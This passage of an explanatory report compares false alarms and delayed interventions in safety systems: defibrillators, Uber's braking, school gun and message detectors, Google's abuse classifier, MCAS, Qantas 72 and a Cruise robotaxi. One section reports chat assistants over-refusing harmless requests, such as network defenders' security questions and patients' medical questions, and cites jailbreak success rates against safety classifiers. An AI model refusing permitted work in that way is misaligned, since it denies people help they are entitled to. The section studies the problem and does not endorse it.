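Later research supports the finding on needless treatment more firmly than the finding on deaths. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that in the ADVANCE III trial, devices that waited for 30 of the last 40 heartbeats to be fast, instead of 18 of 24, delivered 37 percent fewer treatments. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* adds that patients did not faint more often, but the trial found no significant difference in deaths.

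*Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks*, a retrospective analysis of data from another trial, OPTION, found that a higher heart-rate threshold reduced inappropriate shocks from devices that sense only one chamber of the heart. The higher threshold made no difference for devices that sense two chambers, which have more information for telling the rhythms apart.

In 2015, an international group of specialists recommended longer waits before treatment. For patients like those in MADIT-RIT, they advised that the device wait 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 heartbeats, and treat only rhythms above a threshold of 185 to 200 beats per minute. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, a recent single-hospital study, describes settings typical of this approach. The devices record rhythms between 170 and 200 beats per minute without treating them, wait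 about 9 seconds above 200, and act faster above 250 because the patient's circulation may be failing. With modern settings, about 7 percent of patients receive an inappropriate shock within four years.

Longer waits have also harmed some patients. Stuart reported in *AHA* that Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, argued for waiting for certainty in an editorial on MADIT-RIT, though he accepted that devices would miss some important arrhythmias. Wilkoff later helped revise the 2015 guidance after reports of adverse outcomes in patients whose devices followed it. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) adjusted the settings but kept the strategy of waiting. They gave trials and large registries more weight than individual cases, because doctors record failures to treat in detail, while patients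 never know when they have been spared a needless shock.

### When waiting helps

Waiting is worthwhile when

*c* × *H* > *r* × *D*

Here *c* is the chance that the alarm clears during the wait, *H* is the harm of intervening needlessly, *r* is the chance that the hazard is real and persists, and *D* is the extra harm from starting late. Nobody has measured all four for either system, but the cases differ most in *D*. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres between it and Herzberg in one second. In a cardiac arrest from ventricular fibrillation, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent for each minute without a shock, so a wait of 2.5 seconds reduces that chance very little.

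Many slower tachycardias leave even more time. Some defibrillators are worn outside the body and warn the patient before a shock, so that a conscious patient can press a button to stop it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry in which 22 patients cancelled 47 treatments. In 24 of those episodes, the patient had a sustained ventricular tachycardia, which the device is meant to treat, but was still well enough to press the button. Other tachycardias end without treatment, which raises *c*. An emergency on the road can also clear by itself, but a pedestrian may need more than a second to get out of the car's lane.

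In MADIT-RIT's delayed group, the device waited less time before treating faster, more dangerous rhythms. Uber did the opposite, suppressing braking only when the car needed to brake hard, which was when it had the least time. Uber had a reason to do this, since needless hard braking is also the most likely to cause a rear-end crash. But the system could have sounded a warning and braked gently while it checked the hazard, with much less risk.

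The wearable defibrillator and Uber's car both gave a person time to intervene. If the patient does nothing, the defibrillator delivers the shock, so it still treats someone who has lost consciousness. Uber's car instead held back braking and depended on its operator, who was looking at her phone.

The choice of outcome also affects which settings look best. In MADIT-RIT, the conventional settings look best by the share of patients who received appropriate treatment, at 22 percent against 9 and 6 percent in the other two groups, but the conventional group had the most deaths. Even treating a dangerous rhythm does not always lengthen a patient's life. De Sensi and colleagues cite DINAMIT, a trial of 674 patients with recent heart attacks, in which abnormal rhythms killed 12 patients with ICDs and 29 without, but total deaths were almost the same in both groups.

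A test fleet drives too few miles to compare deaths with and without the suppression, since US drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death. But Uber could have simulated crossings like Herzberg's with the suppression on and off, and compared the impact speeds. It simulated her crossing only after the crash, and reported that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her.

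## Wrongful flags and refusals by threat and content detectors

With some detectors, a person checks each alarm and decides whether anyone should act on it. In October 2025, officials at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, checked a gun detector's alert and correctly canceled it in two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed four students. Other detectors of threats and forbidden content can get a person reported or arrested, lock an account, or refuse to answer a question.

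### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches images from school security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), the company's staff review any object that scores above a set threshold before alerting the school. In Baltimore County, the school system's safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that other administrators receive the same messages "for awareness purposes" only.

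On the evening of October 20, Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The school system's timeline, with details from the students' later lawsuit that appear in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, runs as follows:

- 7:04 p.m.: The software flags Allen with a confidence of 90 percent. Omnilert's staff approve the image and forward it.
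- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it. An automated notice of the cancellation goes to everyone who received the alert.
- 7:17: The principal, who has opened the original alert, reports it to the police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after hours, he calls the local precinct.
- 7:21: The police dispatch officers.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

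According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars came. Many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four students kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

Three people certainly knew by 7:06 that the alert was cancelled, because they had cancelled it themselves, and one of them worked for the police. The Baltimore Banner, citing an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported that the alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal, who was one of the 15, told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who said that officers had cleared the grounds. But in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, accuses her of overriding the cancellation. He also asks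 why none of the ten police recipients told the officers on their way to the school. No published account establishes that those officers knew about the cancellation.

The inspector general found that the principal could plausibly have missed the cancellation notice, because anyone who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could overlook the text. The cancellation was a second message that left the first intact, so recipients could still open, capture and forward the picture of a possible gunman. As with the smoke valve on the 737 MAX, two steps each worked, but the failure arose between them. Training might have prevented it, but the school system could not produce attendance records for the training it said it had given.

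Omnilert said at the time that its system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, and the superintendent agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do". When the students sued in November 2026, Omnilert apologised and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system has retrained its administrators and still uses Omnilert in every school, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

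All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with darker skin or in poor light, so checking for bias would require comparing its error rates between groups. The finding is also only about the software, while the grandfather asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

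### What the gun detector's figures count

Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At these rates, fewer than about one in every 2,500 flagged objects required a call.

The lawsuit describes the other 99 percent as false positives. Matthews objects that some of them showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But a call to the police does not mean there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood case, police answered an Omnilert alert at another county school, moved the students and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Because guns in schools are rare, a low share of real guns among the alerts should be expected,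 and staff will routinely have to handle false ones.

Neither percentage counts guns that the software missed. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also had Omnilert, shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. A student injured in the attack is suing the company, alleging that the software was running and failed to detect the handgun. No court has ruled on the claim. Omnilert says it designed the software to find visible firearms, so a gun under clothing is outside its specification. A county councilman said officials had shown him examples of the system helping "prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement quoting him gives no details.

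Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends people anything that could be a firearm "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That threshold is sensible if a false alert takes a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss. At Kenwood the harm was much greater, because armed officers acted on an alert that the reviewers had already rejected.

### Software that monitors pupils' messages

Thousands of US school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The software looks for signs that a pupil might hurt themselves or others, and notifies the school or, in some cases, the police.

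In August 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote a joke about killing all the Mexicans. The surveillance software Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. The Independent's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, an Associated Press story, reports that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell, according to her family. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

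Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The software alerted adults to a private joke, and the law gave them little discretion to decide whether it was a real threat. Gaggle's design depends on adults making that judgement, because software that picks out threatening words cannot reliably tell a threat from a joke.

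Fortune (2025) reported that Gaggle's monitoring software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. According to Futurism, a school board member there defended the software as a trade-off for the greater good. In a district in Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the total, were the subject of an alert within a year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One girl had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor in the district said that even false alarms let her meet and build relationships with pupils she did not know.

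Educators credit the software with saving lives, and at least some of these alerts have probably reached a suicidal child in time. The size of the benefit is unknown. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found little evidence in 2023 of either benefits or harms. Counts of alerts don't measure the benefit, even when the alerts lead to action. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF (2025). Some of those children may have been in real danger and others may have gone through a frightening detention needlessly, but the total doesn't show how many were in each group.

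### Medical photographs and Google's abuse detection

Technology companies find images of child sexual abuse in two ways. In the older method, software compares each file with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. This rarely flags anyone wrongly, but it cannot find new images. Google therefore added a classifier in 2018 that recognises likely abuse in new images. Finding such images can lead police to a child who is still being abused. Google's staff review the images it flags. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse they find to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police.

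In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and his phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. Two days later, Google locked his account, and he lost the email, contacts, family photographs and phone number he had with the company. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, August 2022) describes his case and that of a father in Houston who had photographed his son for a paediatrician.

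Police investigated both men and cleared them, but Google still refused to restore either account. The San Francisco investigator had to write to the father by post because the locked account had cut off the father's phone and email. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash in the San Francisco photographs and had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which the father remembered as an innocent family moment. Google's reviewers were wrong about the medical photographs, whereas the Kenwood reviewers had been right but their decision had not reached the principal in time.

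Google measured its work by the number of reports it filed (more than 600,000 in 2021) and accounts it disabled (about 270,000). The clearinghouse counted more than 4,260 potential new child victims that year. Hill found that the two boys were among them, so two of the system's mistakes were counted as successes.

In 2023, Hill reported that Google had also wrongly flagged an Australian mother, who lost her account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bare bottom to YouTube. Google restored the account after the newspaper asked about the case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2022 that the Irish police had received 4,192 referrals from the US clearinghouse in 2020, confirmed 852 as abuse material and classed 471 as false positives. The referrals came from many companies, so the figures give some idea of how often reports are mistaken but not an error rate for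 Google.

### Refusals by chat assistants

Developers train chat assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and some add safety classifiers, separate programs that score the user's message and the model's answer and block the exchange if a score is too high. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Developers therefore need to report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

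Researchers test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by writing questions that merely resemble dangerous ones. Paul Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest* (2023) has 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a process on a computer, and 200 contrasting requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, refused 38 percent of the harmless questions outright. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Justin Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found that those that refused harmful requests more often mostly refused harmless ones more often too.

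Newer classifiers have greatly reduced this trade-off, at least on average. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a pair that covers questions about weapons of mass destruction. The share of synthetic jailbreak attempts that drew a harmful answer fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a successor refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

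### How a low average hides concentrated refusals

Most people never ask a chat assistant anything that resembles a request for a weapon, so their questions make up most of the traffic over which a refusal rate is averaged. Suppose an assistant receives a million harmless requests a day, of which 1,000 come from survivors of sexual abuse asking about medical examinations or how to report a crime. If it refuses 40 percent of the survivors' requests and 0.01 percent of the rest, it refuses about 500 in all, or 0.05 percent. Survivors receive four-fifths of those refusals, although they send only 0.1 percent of the requests.

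Detectors can also wrongly flag a patient's question because of its wording. Mechlorethamine, a treatment for a lymphoma of the skin, is a nitrogen mustard that international law lists as a chemical weapon. A patient who asks how to store it safely uses some of the same words as a person planning an attack. As with the fathers' photographs, the detector may lack the context that makes the question innocent.

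*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell et al., 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people who defend computer networks, using 2,390 requests from a student cyber defence competition. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with securing systems and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software. They refused more often when users explained that they had authorisation. The percentages are not directly comparable with those from Anthropic's tests, which used different models and tasks, but they show how high refusal rates can be for people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

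### Why developers accept some refusals

Developers accept some needless refusals because they usually cannot tell who is asking, and an attacker can claim to be a nurse or a network defender. They also weigh the harm a refusal prevents against the harm it causes. If a request could help someone kill thousands of people, refusing makes sense even if nearly everyone who asks is honest. The case for refusing is much weaker when the question is about medicines or software and any textbook answers it, because refusing then prevents little harm.

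As an alternative to flat refusal, Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give as much help as they safely could, such as a general explanation without the dangerous details. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), they reported that this made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more useful. In February 2026, OpenAI also began offering less restricted access to security professionals who verify their identity. That could help many of the defenders in Campbell's study, but a company cannot reasonably ask an abuse survivor for proof before it answers her question.

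## Automatic corrections based on faulty sensors

When a safety system wrongly moves a vehicle's controls, the operator has to notice the movement, work out its source and undo it in time, whereas someone who gets a needless refusal from a chat assistant can look for the answer elsewhere. On two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor on each plane wrongly showed that it was close to a stall. Both planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

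### What MCAS was for

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that these engines and their redesigned housings tended to push the nose up further at high angles of attack. US certification rules require, roughly, that pilots pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further, so that they don't stall the plane by accident.

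The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the MAX might have failed the rules on high-speed handling without MCAS. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at those speeds.

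MCAS worked by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser's rear edge that moves with the control column. The stabiliser turns more slowly and stays in its new position. Pilots use it to "trim" the aircraft so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, it can overpower the elevator.

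NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version of MCAS, which was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose, and it turned the stabiliser back when the angle fell again. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels. But if they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

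Boeing designed MCAS as a handling aid, but the review team could not rule out that it also worked as a stall protection system. This mattered because a single failure could set off MCAS, and FAA guidance says that should not happen with a system that identifies stalls.

### One sensor and a growing authority

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS acted on readings from only one. Unlike the industrial shutdown systems that vote among sensors, it did not compare the two.

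Indonesian investigators found that Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News (2019). In March 2016 the company roughly quadrupled this limit, to 2.5 degrees, for low speeds, where the air pushes less on the tail and the stabiliser must move further to have the same effect. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds.

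The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any MCAS software that included the low-speed values. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, and its engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker. According to the NTSB, Boeing did have pilots evaluate the revised function in a simulator, and concluded that the hazard's severity had not changed.

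The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation separately. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so the movements could add up. If a crew undid only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four activations. Boeing had concluded that several false activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim after each one.

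### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the left side of the Lion Air aircraft. On the flight before the accident, the sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew noticed the pattern and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When the captain reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

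A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta on October 29, 2018, as Flight 610. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the nose lifted for take-off. The captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again.

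The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every activation but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to tell 737 MAX crews how to recognise the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots were to set the cutout switches and leave them set.

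Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The stick shaker and other warnings began, and after the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain only partly reversed this. He fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them shortly afterwards.

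The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up. They had to keep pulling on the column and could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, which takes more force as speed and the trim error increase. Two brief electric trim inputs on the flight recorder about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had switched the system back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

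Investigators disagree about the cause of the second sensor failure. According to AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023), Ethiopia's accident bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Flightradar24 reported that the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews for unexpected trim movements. Under either explanation of the sensor failure, one failed part on the outside of the aircraft gave MCAS a false reading, and the design had no second source to check it against.

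The Indonesian investigators also found fault with Lion Air's maintenance and its pilots. But the pilots of Flight 610 had less information than the Ethiopian crew. The draft crew manual described MCAS, but that description was removed during certification. The NTSB points out that Boeing gave airlines the information after the first crash, four months before the second.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

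A functional hazard assessment lists what each system on an aircraft does, how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. The severity class then determines how rare the failure has to be and how much protection the design needs. The usual classes and limits are:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
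| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is below "catastrophic", so a single sensor was acceptable. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the nose-down movement, counter it with the normal controls and retrim the aircraft immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. The NTSB noted that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models.

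Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who wait that long before correcting a fault so that a test does not depend on unusually fast reactions. Unlike an airline pilot on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming. The review team found no studies to support the figure and traced the three-second part of it back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events they expected.

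Boeing rated another MCAS failure hazardous, which limited its probability to 1 in 10 million. Boeing met that limit partly by assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system itself could fail up to about once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard use of the 1-in-1,000 figure, which the FAA's guidance provided for choosing flight tests.

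### Simulator tests without the other alarms

Boeing checked its assumptions by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose going down, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing wanted to know how they would respond to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a failed sensor, and the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts stayed off.

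On the accident flights, the same false reading activated MCAS and set off those alarms. The tests had not included a single fault that did both. The runaway-stabiliser procedure was only one of several that might have seemed to apply. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew performed three checklists, including those for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitude readings.

Accounts differ on how much stabiliser movement Boeing tested. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulations had included MCAS moving the stabiliser to the system's limit. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations. One possible explanation is that Boeing meant the earlier, smaller limit. Neither account describes Boeing testing the combination of repeated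 activations and other alarms that the two crews faced.

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA make Boeing and other manufacturers reassess any design that relied on pilots acting immediately and correctly. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated ways to test such assumptions and require cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. In announcing the recommendations, the NTSB (2019) stressed that it was judging the certification process and had not analysed the pilots' actions.

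According to the international review, Boeing had analysed a combined failure in which one angle-of-attack sensor was lost and the other was wrong. Boeing already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore did not reflect that MCAS had made a much more likely failure, a single wrong sensor, far more dangerous.

Certification of a modified aircraft also focuses on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the previous 737, so they fell outside both groups, although MCAS now depended on them. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, some of which it never updated to cover low speeds. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing. The review team believed that more FAA involvement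 would probably have led to a safer design.

### The redesign

The MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The FAA (2020) then allowed it to fly again with MCAS still installed, after requiring these changes:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS uses both sensors, with safeguards against acting on a false reading |
| MCAS activated again after each correction by the pilots | It activates once, and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
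| Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | MCAS stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft |
| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the alarms together | Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A very rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser and require a quick response | The two flight computers check each other and shut down wrong commands |
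| Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor went undetected | Repairers make an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again |

Comparing the sensors would probably have prevented both accidents, since the readings differed by 20 degrees in one and 59 degrees in the other. The limits on repetition and movement are still useful because two sensors can be wrong together, for example if ice jams both at similar angles. A comparison would miss that error, but MCAS could act only once and the pilots could still control the nose with the column.

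The FAA also no longer allows safe flight to depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This is better than assuming a longer reaction time, because any fixed time would be too short for some crews.

### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors reduce the risk of a false correction but do not eliminate it. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. Two of the aircraft's three independent data units worked normally throughout.

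The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the computers accepted wrong data from one faulty unit despite having two others to compare it with. The computers compared all three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first and second. If either of those differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value instead of the current readings for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike (a brief wrong value). But if another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could treat it as genuine.

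The first unit had started sending spikes about two minutes earlier, probably because its processor was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. The computers responded to false angles of attack by commanding the nose down for less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to about 8.4 degrees below level and lost 650 feet. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

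The pilots regained their altitude, but the computers commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, and everyone survived.

The ATSB knew of no other case of this weakness affecting an A330 or the related A340 in more than 28 million flight hours. The data unit's fault had only three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation. Investigators never established what triggered it, though a high-energy particle from the atmosphere was one possibility. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development in the early 1990s had not revealed the software weakness.

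The ATSB classed the event as hazardous because the weakness was very unlikely to cause anything worse. It also judged that the event's frequency was within the certification limit of 1 in 10 million hours. That is reasonable, but one event is little evidence for such a low rate. The record is also statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 6 million hours. Airbus redesigned the software anyway, and the maker of the data units agreed to improve their self-tests.

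### The record of flight protections

The A330's flight protections limit how far a pilot can take the aircraft towards a stall or other dangerous condition. One false dive in 28 million hours, with no deaths, is a good record. It does not include the number of stalls the protections prevented, so it cannot be used to calculate their net benefit. But together with the MAX's return to service with MCAS, it is evidence against the idea that automatic corrections are inherently too dangerous.

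A steady 20-degree error like Lion Air's would probably have had no effect on the A330, because the other two units would have contradicted it. The A330's false commands were also short, and the pilots could return to level flight after each one. On the original MAX, the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it, and the next activation could move it further. Boeing and Uber had both relied on a person to correct the machine in time, and that person had only seconds.

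A protection can switch itself off when its sensors disagree, but how much risk this adds depends on what the protection was doing. Switching off MCAS seems to add little. Members of the international review flew high-speed turns in a simulator without it and noted nothing unsafe, although they asked the FAA to look further at how the aircraft stalls without such aids.

Air France Flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed probes, and without reliable speeds the computers disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the stall protection. This avoided a correction based on false data, but it left a confused crew to fly without the protection, and they then stalled the aircraft. French investigators found that the sequence of failure messages had not helped the pilots diagnose the problem quickly.

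## The post-crash manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi has to bring itself to a reasonably safe stop when something goes wrong, because nobody on board can take over as pilots can when an airliner's flight protections switch off. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull out of traffic while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

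### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, SAE International's set of definitions for driving automation, which gives the condition's purpose as reducing the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out that the name is misleading, because the risk need not be the lowest possible and J3016 disclaims any safety scope. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can be in a minimal risk condition. The definition also covers only the car's final state, not the movement that gets it there.

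After a minor collision, it is normally sensible to leave the lane, because another driver may hit a stationary car, especially at night, and the car may delay buses and fire engines. California law requires drivers who have damaged only property to stop at the nearest place where they won't impede traffic, but a driver who has injured someone must stop immediately at the scene. To follow these rules, a robotaxi has to determine whether it has injured someone.

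Cruise's software based its response to a collision on what the car had hit and on which side, according to an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released in redacted form. The software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian. If it classified a collision with such an object as frontal, the car made an emergency stop. If it classified the collision as a side impact, the car made an "outermost lane stop", in which it could drive on for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place at the edge of the road. The public version of the analysis does not give Cruise's reasons for this distinction, but one may be that a person struck by the side of a car is less likely to be in front of its wheels.

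### The crash, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

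The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
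| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves forward again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects an apparent fault and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, and Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). Nobody has published an estimate of how much the Nissan, the robotaxi's impact and the dragging each contributed to her injuries.

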